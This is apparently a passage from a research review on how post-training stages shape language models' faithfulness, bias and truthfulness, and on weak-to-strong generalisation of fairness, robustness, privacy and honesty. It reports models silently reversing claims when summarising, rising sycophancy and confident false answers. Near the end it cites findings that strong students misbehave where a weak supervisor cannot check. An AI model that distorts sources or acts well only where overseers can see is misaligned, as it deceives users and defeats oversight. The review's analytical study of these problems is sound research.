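Developers of some newer open models publish a version from each stage of training, so researchers can repeat the stage-by-stage comparison. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such versions and finished models on 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differ only in one claim, which the model should agree with in one document and disagree with in the other. The model summarises each document in a sentence, and another language model judges whether the summary reports the claim as written or openly adds a disclaimer. The "FaithGap" is the share of faithful summaries for claims the model should agree with, minus the share for claims it should disagree with. Every model had a gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

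The table shows how it developed in two families of open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. Their last training stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

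DPO caused most of the damage and made it harder to notice. On documents about safety or social bias, Tülu 3 70B silently reversed the disagreeable claim 6.2% of the time after SFT and 46.9% after DPO.

In the Harvard study, by contrast, SFT caused most of the change in bias and truthfulness. The two results need not conflict, partly because they concern different properties. Silently correcting a false claim makes a model unfaithful to the document, but might improve its score on a truthfulness test. The training data also differ. Li and colleagues took the data for both stages from the same set of conversations, whereas DPO for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 uses new preference data. Li and colleagues' models also first learned to act as assistants during SFT. Finally, the table has no scores from before SFT, so it can't show how much of the first gap SFT created.

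Zahraei and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effect of the DPO algorithm from that of the preference data. Two retraining experiments suggest that the data matter. When they removed safety-related examples from both training stages of an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap on safety documents after DPO fell from 40.4 to 32.9 points. They call safety training a primary driver of the problem, but about four-fifths of the gap remained without those examples. In the other experiment, they reran DPO with pairs in which the preferred response faithfully summarized disagreeable claims, and the overall gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They didn't check whether this made the model less capable or less safe.

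Other work on these model families also finds that the most important stage depends on the property:

- *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 7B more than doubled after DPO. Li and colleagues blame sycophancy for the rise in bias, yet most of that rise came with SFT, so either the stage at which sycophancy appears varies with the data or something else contributed.
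- *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that confident false answers from Tülu 3 8B rose from 1.16% after SFT to 2.79% after DPO and 3.83% after RLVR.
- *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that SFT roughly doubled its overall measure of bias in OLMo 3 7B, to 35.8%, and that DPO and RLVR raised it to 51.5%. If that measure is related to social stereotypes, the result agrees with the Harvard study that SFT adds the most.

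For privacy, *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found that later training stages made some kinds of disclosure more common and others less common.

### Changes inside the model

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Lakkaraju also co-authored, compared the internal states of base models with those of versions after SFT and after full post-training, mainly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. The researchers fed the models true and false statements, recorded the activations in a middle layer, and subtracted the average for false statements from the average for true ones. This difference is a "truthfulness direction", along which the model separates what it treats as true from what it treats as false.

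The direction that separates true from false statements hardly changed. A classifier built from the base Llama model's direction sorted true from false statements inside the trained versions, with accuracy within four percentage points of a classifier built from each version's own direction. The direction for refusing harmful requests did change. When Du and colleagues removed the fully trained Llama model's own refusal direction, the model refused 1% of harmful requests, down from 98%. When they removed the base model's refusal direction instead, it still refused 95%.

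The lower truthfulness scores in the Harvard study might therefore reflect a change in how the models answer, rather than a lost ability to tell true from false. But Du and colleagues didn't study the Pythia models, and they used simple statements about facts such as which country a city is in, while TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions. Researchers could test this explanation directly by tracking the truthfulness direction in the Pythia models through SFT, PPO and DPO, using statements drawn from TruthfulQA.

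## Whether trustworthiness passes from a weak model to a strong one

If fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it already knows, the model might learn well even from a teacher that knows less. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels and ends up better at the task than the weaker model. In *Generalizing Trust*, Sun and colleagues ask whether the same holds for fairness, robustness and privacy.

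### Weak models in place of human supervisors

RLHF works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first posted in December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) point out that this will get harder as models improve. For example, nobody could reliably check a million lines of complicated code. A person supervising a superhuman model would be a weak teacher with a strong student. The researchers had no superhuman models to study, so they used a small model in place of the person and a larger one in place of the superhuman model.

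The researchers fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. The larger model then trained on those labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to estimate the best result it could reach (the "strong ceiling"). Their main measure is the share of the gap that the student closes:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

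If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The student could have just copied its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better because a strong pretrained model should already represent many tasks well, so the labels only have to bring out abilities the model already has. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when it trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. In reward modeling, the task closest to how developers align assistants, students recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

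Methods have improved since. In *Trust Functions*, an ICML 2026 paper, the researchers score each weak label for reliability and discard the doubtful ones. Strong models trained on the remaining labels match and sometimes surpass models trained on correct labels, in areas such as world knowledge and quantitative reasoning. But these are gains in task performance rather than in trustworthiness.

### A loss that lets the student disagree

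Sun and colleagues take their training loss from Burns and colleagues:

loss = (1 − α) · ℓ(student's prediction, weak label) + α · ℓ(student's prediction, student's own answer)

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, which for a definite label is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to that label. The student's "own answer" is its prediction rounded to a definite "yes" or "no". The weight α controls how much the student's own answer counts.

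Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, but the weak label is "no". With α at zero, the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. With α at 0.25, it is 0.75 × 1.61 + 0.25 × 0.22, or 1.26, so the penalty for disagreeing is smaller. The student still moves towards "no", but more slowly. Training lowers the raw score behind "yes" in proportion to the student's probability of "yes" minus α, which here falls from 0.8 to 0.55. The score would rise only if α were above 0.8.

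In Burns and colleagues' experiments, this second term raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. It helped less in the Harvard experiments. Students generally got worse as α rose, so Sun and colleagues kept the maximum α between 0.1 and 0.3. They also trained students on the weak labels alone by setting α to zero.

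### The four properties

The main experiments use a Pythia model with 14 million parameters as the teacher and one with 410 million as the student. Models this small often fail to follow answer formats. Sun and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by adding a layer that outputs a class instead of text, and only the privacy test requires the models to write. Each property has its own regularizer, a change to the training that favours that property.

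| Property | Data and task | Regularizer | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Adult, from the 1994 US census: predict whether a person earns over $50,000 | Penalty when predictions vary with sex | Demographic parity difference |
| Adversarial robustness | AdvGLUE++: six language tasks with inputs altered to mislead | Training on altered inputs as well as clean ones | Accuracy on altered inputs |
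| Style robustness (OOD) | SST-2 sentences rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English: judge the sentiment | Random noise on the word embeddings | Accuracy on rewritten sentences |
| Privacy | 10,000 Enron emails: generate text | Differentially private training | Extraction rate |

For fairness, the training loss gains an extra term for each person:

λ · (a − ā) · prediction

Here a is 1 for one sex and 0 for the other, ā is its average, and λ sets the strength of the term. Averaged over the dataset, the term is λ times the covariance between sex and the prediction. Suppose half the people are men, coded 1. If the model gives every man a 60% chance of a high income and every woman 20%, the covariance is 0.1. If it gives everyone 40%, the covariance is zero. The published formula has no square or absolute value, so the term turns negative when women get higher predictions than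 men on average. If the code follows the formula, only the ordinary loss stops the model from raising women's predictions above men's.

The demographic parity difference is the gap between the share of men and the share of women whom the model predicts to earn over $50,000. It ignores what people actually earn, so even a perfect classifier will show a gap if a larger share of men than women in the data earn that much. Sun and colleagues therefore also compared the predictions for only the men and women who do earn over $50,000, and found the same trend.

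For adversarial robustness, the researchers weight the loss on altered inputs at 0.3 and the loss on clean inputs at 0.7. Five attack methods alter the inputs, for example by adding typos or swapping words for similar ones. The training and test examples come from the same dataset, so the experiment measures robustness to familiar kinds of attack. For style robustness, the researchers add a little random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, which should teach the model to rely less on exact wording.

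Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can influence the finished model. Adding or removing one email can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of exp(ε), plus a small allowance δ. The training algorithm enforces this limit by capping the size of each example's gradient, averaging the gradients, and adding random noise. The researchers test for leaks by giving the model the start of a training email and measuring the extraction rate, which is the fraction of the following tokens that the model reproduces correctly.

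### Three strategies and their results

Sun and colleagues compare three ways of training the pair:

- **No regularization:** both models train only for the task.
- **Weak model only:** the teacher trains with the regularizer, and the student trains on its labels without one.
- **Both models:** the student also trains with the regularizer, on labels from the regularized teacher.

The researchers count a strategy as successful if the student is more trustworthy than its teacher but less trustworthy than the strong ceiling. The ceiling is a strong model trained on correct labels, with the regularizer set to the strength that best balances trustworthiness and accuracy. The table shows where this ranking held in the preprint.

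| Strategy | Fairness | Style robustness | Adversarial robustness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weak model only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The abstract of the ACL version reports the same pattern when both models are regularized. Fairness and the two kinds of robustness pass from the weak model to the strong one, but privacy does not.

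When only the weak teacher model was regularized, the student's accuracy on rewritten sentences was 75%, compared with 72% for the teacher. Regularization raised the teacher's accuracy on adversarial robustness from 71% to 78%, which the student did not surpass. When both models were regularized, the students' advantage over the teacher was statistically significant for fairness and both kinds of robustness.

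For fairness and adversarial robustness, accuracy on the ordinary task fell by no more than 1.5%, while trustworthiness improved by up to 3 percentage points. Sun and colleagues describe the 3-point improvement as a 60% cut in unfairness, which implies that the gap between the sexes started at only about 5 points.

Better general accuracy probably explains the robustness results without any regularization. Robustness is measured as accuracy on altered text, so a student that judges sentiment better in general should also do better on Shakespearean sentences. To show that robustness itself had improved, the researchers could compare how much accuracy each model loses when the text changes. For example, a teacher that falls from 80% to 71% and a student that falls from 85% to 76% are equally sensitive to the change, although the student scores higher.

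### What the student gets from its teacher

When Sun and colleagues regularized only the weak teacher, its strong students became fairer and more robust to attacks than they had been with no regularization. Only the labels in the students' training had changed, so this is the study's clearest evidence that trustworthiness passes from a weak model to a strong one. It is still listed as a failure in the table because the teacher had improved too, and the students did not surpass it.

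The successes with both models regularized are harder to interpret. Fairness met the definition only when the student had its own fairness penalty, which might have been enough by itself. The penalty is calculated from each person's sex and the model's prediction, so it works without a fair teacher or even correct labels. The preprint has no experiment in which a regularized student learns from an unregularized teacher, though the training objective allows this if λ is set to zero for the teacher alone.

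Suppose the fairness gap is 5 points with no regularization and 2 points with both models regularized. If regularizing the student alone also brought the gap to 2 points, the teacher's fairness would have added nothing. If it brought the gap down only to 4 points, regularizing the teacher would account for much of the improvement. The strong ceiling doesn't show which is true, because it is trained with a regularizer but on correct labels. The experiment shows that a developer without correct labels for the student can train a fairer strong model by regularizing both models, but not that regularizing the teacher is necessary.

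Other work gives reasons to doubt that labels alone reliably pass on these properties. In *Robust SuperAlignment* (2025), Dong, Zhang and colleagues found that standard weak-to-strong training typically fails to pass on adversarial robustness in models that handle both images and text. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) covers ordinary distillation, across eight methods for removing bias and four datasets. Students often relied more on misleading correlations than their teachers did. Removing bias carried over best between models of similar size, whereas Sun and colleagues' main student is about 29 times as large as its teacher.

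The mix of people in the data may matter as well. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse a teacher and student whose training data contain different shares of a minority group. In their mathematical model, when the two models represent the groups very differently, the imbalance adds an error to the student proportional to

(minority share in student's data − minority share in teacher's data)²

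The teacher's corresponding error depends on the difference between its training data and the test data. Suppose the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test data. The squared differences are 0.09 for the student and 0.01 for the teacher, so this part of the student's error is nine times the teacher's. If the groups are distinct enough, the student does worse than its teacher no matter how many weak labels it gets.

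Experiments with image classifiers broadly agreed with the theory. When the teacher had trained on imbalanced data, giving the student more balanced data reduced its advantage. Liu and colleagues improved the results by retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident. They measured accuracy, including accuracy on the worst-served group, so their findings don't carry over directly to demographic parity. Still, Sun and colleagues took the teacher's and student's data from the same dataset, which probably gave the two similar proportions of men and women. Those proportions may differ when a hospital trains a student on its own patients, using a teacher from elsewhere.

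### Why privacy could not succeed

The privacy failures in the table are not decisive, because no student could have met the definition. It requires the student's extraction rate to be lower than the weak teacher's and higher than the strong ceiling's, but the ceiling was no more private than the teacher. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data.

| Strategy | Teacher's extraction rate | Student's extraction rate |
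|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 18% | 45% |
| Weak model only | 14% | 44% |
| Both models | 14% | 26% |

Private training of the teacher lowered the student's rate by one percentage point, and private training of the student lowered it by another 18. For this property, then, most of the reduction came from training the student directly.

Sun and colleagues explain that the teacher made so little difference because the teacher and student trained on separate sets of emails, and they measured each model's leakage on its own set. The teacher's privacy guarantee covers only the emails in its own set, so it doesn't protect the student's. A second test, in which an attacker tries to tell whether an email was in the training data, also showed no transfer.

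A more natural test of transfer would be whether the student leaks the *teacher's* emails. In theory, if the teacher is differentially private, a student that learns about those emails only through the teacher's labels inherits the teacher's privacy guarantee for them. This is because further computation on a private model's outputs can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again, a property called post-processing. Earlier methods such as PATE, which Sun and colleagues cite, use distillation to produce a single model with provable privacy.

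The choice of data complicates both tests. Pythia's pretraining data, a public text collection called the Pile, already includes Enron emails. Some of the extracted text may come from that data, which private fine-tuning doesn't protect. Measuring the extraction rate before fine-tuning would show how much. The privacy test in the RLHF study doesn't have this problem because the secret appears in the conversation itself.

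### Other model sizes

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiments with teachers of 14 and 70 million parameters and students of 410 million and 1 billion. For fairness, style robustness and adversarial robustness, they also paired the smallest teacher with a 6.9-billion-parameter student. They have no privacy result for this student because their software for private training couldn't spread a model that large over several processors. With both models regularized, the 6.9-billion-parameter student again did better than its teacher on all three properties.

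Adversarial robustness was the exception among the other pairs. Neither student showed the expected improvement over the 70-million-parameter teacher, even when teacher and student were both regularized. Sun and colleagues suggest that the strong model may be able to learn robustness independently, or that the smaller difference in size changes how the transfer works. A simpler possibility is that the larger teacher was more robust and therefore harder to beat. In that case, the success with the 14-million-parameter teacher would be due as much to that teacher's weakness as to what it passed on.

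*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines newer student models that learn safe behaviour from reasoning models. The safety they gained wasn't proportional to the teacher's size or capability, and small teachers caused a larger drop in the general usefulness of large students.

### Safety and honesty

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024), presented at an ICLR 2025 workshop, tested other properties on small models from the GPT-1 and GPT-2 generation. It avoids the problem of the missing control because the student has no regularizer of its own. On the safety task, recognising unsafe prompts, the weak teacher scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, so the student recovered 18% of the gap.

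For toxicity, where lower is better, the scores were 0.259, 0.222 and 0.200. Ye and colleagues report a recovered gap of 37%, but their formula gives 63%. They don't report how toxic the stronger model was before it learned from the teacher, so its toxicity may already have been low. The safety result is modest, and recognising an unsafe prompt is different from refusing to answer it.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Honesty Alignment via Learning-to-Rank Supervision*, worked with more capable models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They define honesty as answering correctly when the model knows the answer and admitting uncertainty when it doesn't. A correct answer earns 3 points, a justified "I don't know" earns 2, an unnecessary "I don't know" earns 1, and a confident mistake earns 0. They used 2,000 labelled questions per dataset to train a small network to rank a model's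 candidate answers by honesty, then fine-tuned the model on the top-ranked answers. They report better honesty than with existing methods.

The "weak" supervisor in this case, however, is a three-layer network that reads the strong model's own internal states, not a separate model. The result supports the idea that a little supervision can bring out what a strong model already represents, but it can't show that honesty passes from one model to another.

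Good average scores can also hide failures that the teacher can't detect. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Super(ficial)-alignment* that strong students can behave well in areas the weak teacher knows but misbehave in areas it doesn't, and that the problem worsens as the capability gap grows.
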